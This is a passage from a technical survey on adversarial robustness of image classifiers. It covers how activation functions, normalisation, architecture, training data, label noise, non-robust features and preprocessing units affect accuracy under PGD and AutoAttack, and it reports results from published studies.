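With $\alpha = 10$, moving the input from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ changes this slope only from 0.48 to 0.52. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a one-step attack and ordinary gradients reached 33.0% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD at 4/255. Accuracy was 34.5% when only the training attack used the smooth slope, 35.8% when only the network updates did, and 36.9% when both did.

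Using parametric softplus for the output as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. The best function was SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which reached 42.3%, while clean accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.7%. A stronger training attack and longer training were not substitutes for smooth gradients. Adding a second attack step raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and doubling the training time lowered it by 1.8 points.

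The benefit is smaller in other settings. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported that SiLU improved results on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 points without extra data and 1.13 points with it. Other smooth functions did not help consistently, and ReLU remained a good choice. One possible reason is that Xie and colleagues trained with a single attack step, where better gradients would improve the attack most. Peng and colleagues also used a fast one-step method to compare activation functions on ImageNet, where SiLU alone added 3.5 points.

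### Scaling the activations

A newer approach leaves the activation function alone and rescales its outputs, which are called activations. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, insert a small module called A3 near the end of a network. It works as follows:

1. A learned mask $m$ sorts the channels into two groups, marked 1 and 0.
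2. The module adds up the absolute activations of all channels, $s_1$, and of the channels marked 1, $s_2$, then computes $f = \ln(1+s_2)/\ln(1+s_1)$.
3. It multiplies the activations in channels marked 1 by $1-f$ and those in the other channels by $f$.

If $s_1 = 1{,}000$ and $s_2 = 100$, then $f$ is about 0.67, so the module keeps a third of the signal in the marked channels and two thirds in the others. During training, the module also produces an amplified version by adding the same proportions instead of subtracting them. An extra loss term penalises the network if the weakened version does worse under attack than the amplified version does on clean images.

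With adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, A3 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 58.66%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack only from 44.28% to 47.28%. With the module switched off, the trained network still had a gain of 2.44 points under both attacks.

The scaling therefore added 7.1 points under PGD and only 0.56 under AutoAttack. This suggests the scaling mostly makes errors harder for PGD to find, although Gonçalves and colleagues designed the module to be differentiable to avoid gradient masking. Most of the improvement under AutoAttack comes from what the rest of the network learned while training with the module and its extra losses.

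### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation standardises the signals inside a network to make training faster and more stable. For a unit with input $h$, it computes

$$\tilde h = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that unit's inputs, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of examples. Afterwards, the network uses stored averages.

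*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with and without batch normalisation under standard training. For VGG, an older convolutional design, batch normalisation raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%. On SVHN, it lowered accuracy under PGD from 27% to 10%. The networks kept some accuracy partly because the attack was weak. Its $L_\infty$ budget was 0.03 on images rescaled to unit variance, which is probably about 2/255 on the original pixel scale.

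Galloway and colleagues attributed the loss to normalisation distorting the distances between inputs. Each layer removes the information in the mean and variance of its signals, and small differences between batches grow as more normalised layers are added. When they replaced batch normalisation with weight decay, vulnerability no longer rose with input dimension, which supports the earlier point that dimension alone is not the cause.

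Another explanation, from *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020), is that the stored averages suit only inputs that resemble the training data, and an attack deliberately shifts the signals away from them. If this were the whole problem, normalisation methods that use no stored averages should not reduce robustness. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) tested three such methods in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. Layer normalisation standardises all the channels of one input together, group normalisation standardises them in groups, and instance normalisation standardises each channel separately. The table gives results for ResNet-50 with standard training, under PGD at an $L_2$ budget of 0.25.

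| Normalisation | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.15% | 29.24% | 71.60% | 28.00% |
| Batch | 95.60% | 9.15% | 76.54% | 19.50% |
| Layer | 90.37% | 7.24% | 71.08% | 17.38% |
| Group | 92.61% | 6.43% | 74.69% | 20.34% |
| Instance | 93.40% | 10.80% | 67.97% | 13.65% |

All four normalisation methods reduced robustness, so stored averages cannot be the only cause. Layer normalisation also lowered accuracy, so normalisation does not simply trade robustness for accuracy.

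Benz and colleagues proposed that normalisation makes networks rely more on non-robust features, the predictive but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. As evidence, they measured how closely the loss gradient at an image matched the gradient at a slightly noisy copy. The match was worse with batch normalisation throughout standard training. This also fits the curvature measurements, because the gradient changes quickly where the loss is strongly curved. Most of the other structural and training choices they tested in the same way had no significant effect.

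Under adversarial training, the gradients matched almost perfectly and batch normalisation made little difference on CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation can matter more when training mixes clean and attacked images, because the two kinds produce activations with different means and variances, and a single set of stored averages fits neither well. Storing a separate set for each kind doesn't solve the problem, because new images aren't labelled as clean or attacked.

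Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-50 without normalisation layers on an equal mixture of clean and attacked ImageNet images. It reached 74.06% accuracy on clean images and 23.56% under a PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 59.28% and 13.57% for adversarial training with batch normalisation. The difference is large, but removing normalisation was not the only change, because the new network standardised its weights instead of its activations.

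Batch normalisation can also help make a network robust. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, adversarially fine-tuned only the batch normalisation layers of a CIFAR-10 network with fragile features, and the network became moderately robust. Adversarially training only these layers in a network with random features did not produce meaningful robustness. Rescaling and shifting features can therefore recover some robustness, provided that standard training has already made the features useful.

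### Patches and convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image, so each output depends on a neighbourhood of pixels. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then update each patch's numbers using information from every other patch, including distant ones, with weights that depend on the patches' contents.

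Peng and colleagues tested only the first difference. They replaced the stem of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with one that splits the image into non-overlapping patches four pixels wide, and accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose from 30.59% to 31.68%. A convolutional stem that delayed part of the downsampling reached 33.08%. They then made the patches overlap by moving the window three, two or one pixels at a time instead of four. Accuracy rose as the overlap increased, to 32.41%, 32.83% and 33.20%.

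Dividing the input abruptly, without overlap, therefore seems to reduce robustness by about 1.5 points in this setting. The layers after the stem were all convolutional, so the experiment did not test whether attention itself helps or hurts. Transformers also usually contain layer normalisation, which reduced robustness in Benz and colleagues' convolutional networks, and often use smooth activations such as GELU, which improved it in Peng and colleagues' tests. Comparing a standard transformer with a standard ResNet would combine the effects of all these differences.

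In Madan and colleagues' camera-move experiment, a transformer failed more often than a ResNet-18. The experiment involved neither adversarial training nor a limit on how much each pixel could change, so we cannot use it to rank the two designs for $L_\infty$ attacks.

### Networks with bounded Lipschitz constants

The components above improve measured robustness without guaranteeing it. Certification by score gaps can guarantee a useful margin if the network's design keeps its Lipschitz constant small. Suppose the whole list of scores has an $L_2$ Lipschitz constant of $L$. The gap between any two scores can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$ per unit of $L_2$ distance, so the margin satisfies

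$$r_2(x) \ge \frac{f_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}f_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

If an image of a cat scores 2.4 for "cat" and 1.0 for the runner-up, "dog", and $L = 1$, the label cannot change within a distance of $1.4/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.99$.

One way to limit $L$ is to limit each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. For layers connected in sequence, $L is at most the product of these norms, as long as the activation functions don't stretch changes, which ReLU doesn't. Ten layers that each have a spectral norm of 1 give $L \le 1$. Raising each norm to 1.5 raises the bound to about 58 and reduces the guaranteed distance in the example from 0.99 to 0.017.

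A single unconstrained component can greatly weaken the guarantee. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}$. If $\gamma = 1$ and the stored variance is 0.01, the factor is about 10, and one such layer reduces the guaranteed distance from 0.99 to about 0.1. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes this conflict and reports that controlling the convolutional layers alone may bring little benefit. Removing batch normalisation improved robustness but noticeably reduced test accuracy and made training harder. The paper instead proposes keeping these layers and limiting $\gamma$ so that no channel's factor exceeds a chosen value.

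Limiting how much a network amplifies small differences between inputs can also restrict the functions it can represent, because it must still separate the classes. Huang and colleagues cite several methods that constrain or penalise the Lipschitz constant, and later work that found theoretical and experimental limitations in these methods. They used the constant to analyse networks but did not train networks to limit it.

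### Automated design

Architecture search automates these choices by generating many designs, training them and keeping the best. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) looked for designs that are robust even without adversarial training. Its search started from NSGA-Net, a network found by an earlier search, and randomly changed the layers and connections. Each run lasted 100 generations and produced four new candidates per generation, each trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for at most 30 minutes.

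Their score combined clean accuracy, $C$, with accuracy under the one-step attack at 8/255, $A$, measured only on images that the candidate had classified correctly:

$$F = \frac{17\,CA}{C+16A}.$$

The formula gives clean accuracy much more weight. The winner had $C = 0.875$ and $A = 0.333$, for a score of 0.80. Valentim and colleagues chose the one-step attack because it took little compute and because a stronger attack would probably have reduced every candidate's accuracy almost to zero, leaving almost no differences in robustness to select for.

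They then trained the winner and NSGA-Net ten times each, for longer than before. The attack results in the table again cover only images that the network had classified correctly.

| Test | NSGA-Net, standard | NERO-Net, standard | NSGA-Net, adversarial | NERO-Net, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.55% | 93.47% | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| One-step attack, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 39.73% | 47.88% | 64.93% | 60.09% |
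| 20-step PGD, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.13% | 50.75% | 44.69% |
| 20-step PGD, $L_2$ 0.5 | 0.28% | 8.69% | 64.45% | 72.83% |

After standard training, NERO-Net's advantage under the one-step attack almost disappeared under PGD at the same budget. The search had probably found a network on which a single gradient step works poorly, not one with a much larger margin. The $L_2$ result suggests some real improvement, but the network still failed on more than 90% of the images.

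After adversarial training, NSGA-Net was more robust than NERO-Net to $L_\infty$ attacks, reversing their earlier ranking. Under AutoAttack, NSGA-Net kept 47.13% of its correct answers and NERO-Net kept 40.40%, although NERO-Net had 26.7 million parameters and NSGA-Net had 3.4 million. Valentim and colleagues suggested that NERO-Net needed more data and a different training schedule because of its size. They also pointed to its better $L_2$ results, which persisted under a shortened version of AutoAttack.

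### Separating architecture from training

Valentim and colleagues avoided adversarial training during the search because they thought it would hide what the architecture contributed. But their results show that a design's ranking after standard training may not predict its ranking after adversarial training. Searching with adversarial training would address this, but it would take much more compute and would favour designs that suit the particular training recipe.

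Training every network with the same recipe can still favor some designs over others. Xie and colleagues' experiment shows that changing an activation function also changes the attacks generated during training, and a learning rate or training time chosen for one design may suit another badly. Tuning the recipe separately for each network would be fairer in one sense, but then differences in tuning could account for the result.

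Training and evaluation choices can affect measured robustness more than architecture does. In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, changing the network's widths raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.85 points, while testing the standard network at its best checkpoint instead of its last raised it by 3.12 points. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, redesigning a 37-million-parameter WideResNet added 3.5 points under ordinary adversarial training, while keeping the original design and switching to a training recipe with a million synthetic images added 13.2 points.

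## How the quantity, labels and content of training data shape the boundary

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys 77 papers on data and robustness and sorts them by eight properties of a dataset: number of examples, dimension, distribution, density, concentration, separation between classes, label quality, and properties specific to one domain, such as the fineness of detail in images. Dimension and concentration underlie the results on spheres and noise described earlier. Dataset builders can influence the other six, but seldom one at a time. For example, removing ambiguous images also makes the dataset smaller and moves the classes apart.

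### Why robustness takes more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* compares the examples needed for accuracy and for robustness in a model simple enough to solve. Each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, so an example with label $y = \pm 1$ is

$$x = y\theta + \sigma z.$$

Here $z$ is standard normal noise, and $\theta$, the mean of the positive class, has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level $\sigma$ may be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

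A learner who has seen one example can use $w = yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier. The noise in each coordinate may be much larger than the signal, but the score adds up all the coordinates, so the signal accumulates while the noise mostly cancels. The paper proves that, with high probability, this classifier has an error rate of at most 1%.

An $L_\infty$ attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which depends on the sizes of the weights but not their signs, so the noise in the weights does not cancel under attack. Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma = 5$. The one-example classifier gives new inputs an average score of about 10,000 in favour of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it misclassifies roughly 0.004% of them. Its weights have an average size of about 4.1, so an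 attack with a budget of 0.25 lowers each score by about 10,200 and makes the classifier misclassify about half the inputs. If the learner averages four examples, the noise in the weights halves, the same attack lowers the score by only 5,400, and the error rate under attack is about 0.03%.

While noise dominates, the average size of a weight after $n$ examples is about $0.8\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attack fails once $\varepsilon$ times this size is well below 1, which takes on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples. At the highest noise level allowed, $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, so robustness needs about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, while one example is still enough for accuracy.

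A better learning algorithm can't avoid this, because every method has an expected error rate close to 50% under attack if $\theta$ is random and $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$. With so few examples, the best estimate of each coordinate of $\theta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so an attacker can subtract the entire estimate from an image and remove all the information the learner could use to identify its class. One such perturbation per class works against any classifier trained on the same examples.

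For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, but the theorem can't tell us how many more images CIFAR-10 needs, because its constants are unspecified and real images don't follow a Gaussian distribution. The extra data needed for robustness also depends heavily on the distribution. In the paper's second model, every pixel is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches a class template slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and needs no more data for robustness than for accuracy. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, which may be why researchers achieved $L_\infty$ robustness early on that dataset. According to Xiong and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that the gap in data requirements disappears for linear classifiers if the classes are much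 farther apart than the perturbation budget.

On CIFAR-10, the shortage of data appears as overfitting. In 2018, an adversarially trained wide residual network could classify every attacked training image correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%. On subsets of SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

### More images without more labelling

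Extra training images don't need human labels. Xiong and colleagues describe how Uesato's and Carmon's groups independently trained a classifier on labelled images, used it to guess labels for unlabelled ones, and added those images to adversarial training. In the Gaussian model, this closes the gap between accuracy and robustness, but it takes more unlabelled examples than it would labelled ones, probably because some guesses are wrong. Both groups also reported gains on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

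Gowal and colleagues replaced the extra photographs with generated images and still increased robust accuracy significantly. They attributed the gain to the diversity of the generated images, since simpler methods such as cropping helped less. Bartoldson and colleagues later took this approach much further, but their scaling laws imply that poor image quality limits how much robustness more images can add.

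Dataset distillation takes the opposite extreme, compressing a training set into a few synthetic images per class, chosen so that a network trained on them does nearly as well as one trained on the original. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, tested several distillation methods on small convolutional networks. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for sets of 10 and 50 images per class, with PGD at an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

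| Distillation method | Clean, 10 images | Clean, 50 images | PGD, 10 images | PGD, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRe²L | 37.53% | 63.28% | 13.09% | 16.12% |
| D⁴M | 48.16% | 69.81% | 20.14% | 23.08% |
| ROME | 47.94% | 60.21% | 24.01% | 20.90% |
| C²R | 48.31% | 64.73% | 29.12% | 27.04% |

Using five times as many images raised clean accuracy by 12 to 26 points but changed accuracy under attack by only about 3 points, up or down. As in the Gaussian model, clean accuracy improves before robustness does. But the study's definition of distillation assumes ordinary training on the synthetic images, which does not discourage a fragile boundary.

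ROME and C²R, the team's own method, make robustness one of the goals of distillation. C²R concentrates on the synthetic images that an attack brings closest to a wrong label. It also moves each image's internal representation closer to that of its attacked version and further from other classes. With ten images per class, these two changes raised average accuracy across the attacks tested from 24.81% to 28.41%. Either change alone achieved between a third and just over half of the gain.

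### How a wrong label creates a nearby error

Networks with standard training can fit every training example, including those with wrong labels, and still classify new images well. Researchers call this benign overfitting. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can make networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. If a network has learned to label one cat photograph a dog, every cat photograph that a small perturbation can turn into that one has an adversarial example.

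In a training set of 50,000 images, 1% label noise gives 500 mislabelled images. Suppose the images fall evenly into 50 clusters of radius $\rho$, each containing a single true class. Each cluster receives ten wrong labels on average, and the chance that at least one cluster receives none is about 0.2%. If every cluster has at least one, every new image is within $2\rho$ of a mislabelled training image. Any classifier that fits the whole training set therefore has a robust accuracy of zero at a budget of $2\rho$, whatever its architecture. Its clean accuracy could still be 100%, because it might be wrong only at those 500 points.

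Sanyal and colleagues' theorem generalises this example. If $k$ balls of radius $\rho$ together contain a share $c_1$ of the data, each ball contains at least a share $c_2/k$, and a proportion $\eta$ of the labels are flipped at random, then

$$n \ge \frac{k}{\eta c_2}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$$

examples are enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits them all has an error rate of at least $c_1$ under attacks of size $2\rho$. At a fixed noise rate, more data therefore makes this kind of vulnerability worse, as long as the model keeps fitting every label.

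The theorem has little direct bearing on photographs, since two pictures of cats usually differ by far more than 8/255 per pixel value. However, its guarantee requires errors only at isolated points, and a network with continuous scores that is confidently wrong at one point is also wrong around it. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of the theorem and shows that the kinds of function a model favours can greatly increase the damage. It also reports that natural labelling mistakes harm robustness less than random ones. This may be because natural mistakes fall mostly on ambiguous images, which would be close to a boundary anyway. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that fitting noise can make the error under attack grow without limit even when the true function is robust.

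Whether a model can fit a wrong label depends on how it represents the input. In one of Sanyal and colleagues' examples, the inputs lie near whole numbers on a line, and the class depends on certain binary digits of the nearest whole number. A model restricted to rules of this type cannot fit the mislabelled points, so it follows the majority and stays correct when an input moves by less than 1/4. A model that can choose any set of intervals puts a tiny interval around each mislabelled point. This model can still classify unperturbed new inputs perfectly, but with enough training data, at least 10% of new inputs have an adversarial example, however small the allowed perturbation.

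In MNIST experiments, networks trained to zero training error became more vulnerable as label noise increased. The original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets also contain several wrong labels. Adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of these mislabelled images, but they also failed to fit unusual images with correct labels. Test sets contain similar unusual images, which partly explains why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Removing the wrong labels did not make networks robust, and memorised noise accounted for only part of their vulnerability.

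Correct labels can also be too coarse. Networks trained on CIFAR-100's finer categories had higher robust accuracy than networks trained on the same images with coarser labels, perhaps because telling similar subclasses apart encourages better features. Li, Fan and colleagues instead added new digits to the task, which lowered robustness.

### Wrong labels created by adversarial training

Adversarial training gives every attacked image the label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argued that this creates label noise even if the dataset had none. Suppose an attack changes clear pictures of cats so that "cat" is right with a probability of only 90%. Labelling them all "cat" amounts to about 10% label noise, although "cat" is still the best single label for each picture. Attacks at the usual budget changed some of Bartoldson and colleagues'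 images so much that people could no longer recognise the original class.

To isolate the effect, the team attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, then trained a network on them in the standard way. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the network overfitted strongly, and its test error fell at first and then rose. It did not overfit when the images contained Gaussian noise instead, even at 80/255, so large perturbations alone did not cause the overfitting.

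The team's remedy replaces each label with a mixture of the original label and the prediction of a network that has already had adversarial training:

$$\lambda f(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\,e_y.$$

Here $e_y$ gives all the probability to the original class, and a temperature $T$ above 1 makes the network's prediction $f$ less confident. $T$ and $\lambda$ take the values that best predict the labels of attacked validation images, which are 1.47 and 0.8 for CIFAR-10. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, at the best point during training and at the end.

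| Dataset | Original labels, best | Original labels, end | Mixed labels, best | Mixed labels, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

The mixed labels nearly eliminated robust overfitting but raised the best accuracy by less than two points. They also discourage overconfidence, which might help even if every label were correct, so the improvement doesn't prove that label noise caused the overfitting.

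### Examples that adversarial training is better without

In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, the same three researchers, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), asked whether some correctly labelled images also do harm. They scored each image by the share of training epochs in which the network correctly classified its attacked version. The rankings were similar across architectures and training methods. Low-scoring images were mostly ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

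The team then removed the lowest-scoring images and repeated the adversarial training from scratch. Removing up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by less than 1%, while removing as many images at random lowered it quickly. On CIFAR-10, removing fewer of the lowest-scoring images increased robust accuracy, and robust overfitting disappeared once about 30% of the images were removed. This agrees with Li, Fan and colleagues' experiment on discarding hard examples.

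Removing ambiguous images also narrowed the gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack, so these images may make a network look more robust under PGD than it is. Dong and colleagues suspected that they lie close to the boundary and complicate the loss around them, which would make the attacker's search harder.

The score is partly circular as a measure of quality, because it selects the images that adversarial training already handles well. Standard training on the ambiguous half of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean accuracy than standard training on the other half. On that other half, standard and adversarial training reached comparable clean accuracy. The usual gap between them may have shrunk partly because standard training had lost some of its most informative examples.

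Robustness can also change when every image keeps its meaning and label. Xiong and colleagues describe experiments in which Ding and colleagues smoothed MNIST images and saturated CIFAR-10 images. Saturation pushes pixel values towards the extremes. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but robustness fell gradually on the smoothed MNIST images and rose on the saturated CIFAR-10 images, which is consistent with the Gaussian and two-valued models. Saturation also tends to move images farther apart, so a given perturbation becomes smaller relative to the distance between them. Robust accuracies on two datasets are therefore hard to compare even at the same perturbation budget.

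### Whether the classes are too close together

No classifier could be both accurate and robust if images of different classes were closer together than the largest perturbation an attacker can make. Yang and colleagues measured these distances in 2020 and found that the classes in real image datasets were farther apart than the usual perturbation budgets. Robustness need not conflict with accuracy when classes are this far apart, as Sanyal and colleagues point out. Earlier proofs that the two must conflict used distributions that no classifier could separate robustly.

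If every pair of images from different classes is more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier can give each image's label to every point within $\varepsilon$ of it without giving any point two labels. This classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy on those images. In that case, the loss of clean accuracy in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models must be due to the training method, the model or the limited data, not to overlap between the measured images.

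Even if existing images are separated, new ones may be closer together, and an image's true class may change within the perturbation budget. If an attack makes the original class unrecognisable, a classifier that keeps the old label would disagree with people about what the picture shows.

Other estimates also leave room for improvement, but differ on how much. Xiong and colleagues report that Bhagoji et al. used the distance between class distributions to calculate the lowest possible error under attack for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found it was lower than the best defences had achieved. Zhang and Evans also accounted for label uncertainty, and concluded that CIFAR-10 networks were closer to the limit than earlier estimates had implied.

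### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Even well-separated classes with perfect labels can contain patterns that lead a network towards a fragile boundary. Ilyas and colleagues defined these patterns for two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

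$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho,$$

and $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still agrees with the label after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

The two-dimensional example of boundary tilting has one feature of each kind if its second axis carries a weak real signal. Suppose the class means are $\pm 1$ and $\pm 0.01$ on the two axes, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.01. After scaling, the average agreement with the label is 0.96 for the first axis and 0.71 for the second. A perturbation of 0.1 lowers the agreement to 0.86 on the first axis and to $-6.4$ on the second, where the feature then points strongly to the wrong class. Standard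 training does not discourage the use of this second feature, since it helps on unaltered inputs.

To find out whether real images contain such features, the team built two kinds of modified dataset. The first aimed to keep only robust features:

1. Train a network adversarially, and let $g(x)$ be the activations just before its final layer.
2. For each training image $x$, start from another training image chosen at random.
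3. Adjust that image by gradient descent until its activations are close to $g(x)$, and give it the label of $x$.

Features that the robust network does not use keep their values from the random starting image, so they no longer predict the label. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with a network that had only standard training. The table shows how new CIFAR-10 networks performed on the original test set, with robust accuracy at two $L_2$ budgets.

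| Training set | Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the rebuilt images therefore gave considerable robustness. Up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a version of the CW attack did not remove it. The result was the same when the new network had a different architecture from the robust one, which suggests that the images did not simply encode the robust network's weights.

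The second kind of dataset did the reverse. In one version, described earlier, images were perturbed towards random classes and relabelled to match, and a new network trained on them reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test images. A stricter version, with the same $L_2$ budget of 0.5, always used the next class on the list as the target, so all birds were labelled "cat" and all cats "deer". A network that learned the visible shapes from these images would classify real cats as deer and get almost everything wrong. Networks trained on this version correctly classified 43.7% of ordinary test images on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, so they must have learned largely from the faint perturbations.

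This also suggests that adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features. When the team trained five architectures on the stricter dataset, those that learned more from it were more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

### Replies and rival accounts

In a reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples designed not to transfer to other networks. A network trained on them with their target labels did not classify ordinary images well, so those perturbations carried no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist but maintained that useful non-robust features are enough to keep a network vulnerable.

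Gabriel Goh showed that a network can gain a small amount of accuracy from perturbations with random targets because they also change robust features slightly. The stricter dataset avoids this leakage because its robust features point to the wrong class. Goh also noted that a feature could meet the definition by combining a useful robust pattern with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that networks trained on such combinations would not have classified new images correctly.

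It is less clear what the features look like. One proposal is that they are fine detail that people cannot see. According to Xiong and colleagues, however, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that convolutional networks tend to have smaller margins against smooth, low-frequency changes than against fine ones. Adversarial training mostly enlarged the margins for fine detail. A network that learns to ignore fine detail may lose accuracy on the classes that need it.

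### When a fragile boundary is the right one for accuracy

When data contain non-robust features, even the most accurate boundary can be vulnerable to small perturbations. In the two-dimensional example, the most accurate classifier has weights proportional to each axis's mean divided by its variance, or about $(11, 100)$. Its error rate is 0.03%, but its margin at each mean is only 0.12, and unlimited data would not move the boundary because it is already the most accurate one.

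Ilyas and colleagues calculated what adversarial training does to Gaussian classes of this kind. It learns the true means but replaces the variance $s$ in each direction with a larger value:

$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With $\lambda = 100$, the variance used for the first axis rises only from 0.09 to 0.11, but for the second it rises from 0.0001 to 0.011. The weights become about $(9.2, 0.9)$ and the margin at each mean rises to almost 1, while the error rate increases only to 0.04%. Adversarial training thus gives up most of the information on the second axis. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this is also why robust learning needs more examples, since each one has less usable information left.

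A real network's boundary is probably fragile both because it relies on non-robust features and because of errors in training. Standard training on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt to remove non-robust features achieved 48% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25, compared with 82% for adversarial training on the originals, so removing the features this way was not enough. Where the boundary bends around wrong labels, or passes close to the images for no reason in the data, moving it away should not reduce accuracy. But if the boundary follows a faint pattern that predicts the class, a larger margin means giving up that pattern, and accuracy will fall unless the network can learn enough from the robust features to replace it.

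## How resizing, normalising and encoding change the attack surface

When an attacker adds $\delta$ to an input, the values that reach the network change by

$$g(x+\delta) - g(x),$$

where $g$ is the preprocessing. This difference can be smaller than $\delta$, larger than it, or zero. Suppose $g$ halves an image's width by averaging neighbouring pixels in pairs. Raising both pixels of a pair by 10 brightness levels raises their average by 10, but raising one and lowering the other leaves the average unchanged.

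The whole system's margin is the length of the smallest $\delta$ that pushes $g(x+\delta)$ across the boundary. It can differ greatly from the network's margin at $g(x)$.

### Normalisation and the units of a budget

Normalisation subtracts a fixed mean from each pixel value and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. Both numbers come from the training images. For a CIFAR-10 colour channel with a standard deviation of 0.247, a perturbation of 8/255 becomes

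$$\frac{8/255}{0.247} \approx 0.127.$$

The perturbation is numerically four times larger, but the distance to the decision boundary has grown by the same factor, so the same altered file still gets the same label and the system is no more or less vulnerable.

Confusing normalised and pixel units leads to false comparisons. An attack that moves the normalised values by 8/255 moves the original pixel values by only about 2/255, so a network tested this way looks much more robust than one tested at 8/255 in pixel units. Certified distances need the same conversion, so 0.5 in normalised units is about 0.12 in pixel units. Galloway and colleagues, for example, used a budget of 0.03 on rescaled images for their batch normalisation results. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used both units but labelled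 them clearly. They gave attack budgets as percentages of the pixel range and training strengths in normalised units, which readers have to multiply by 0.2 to get pixel units.

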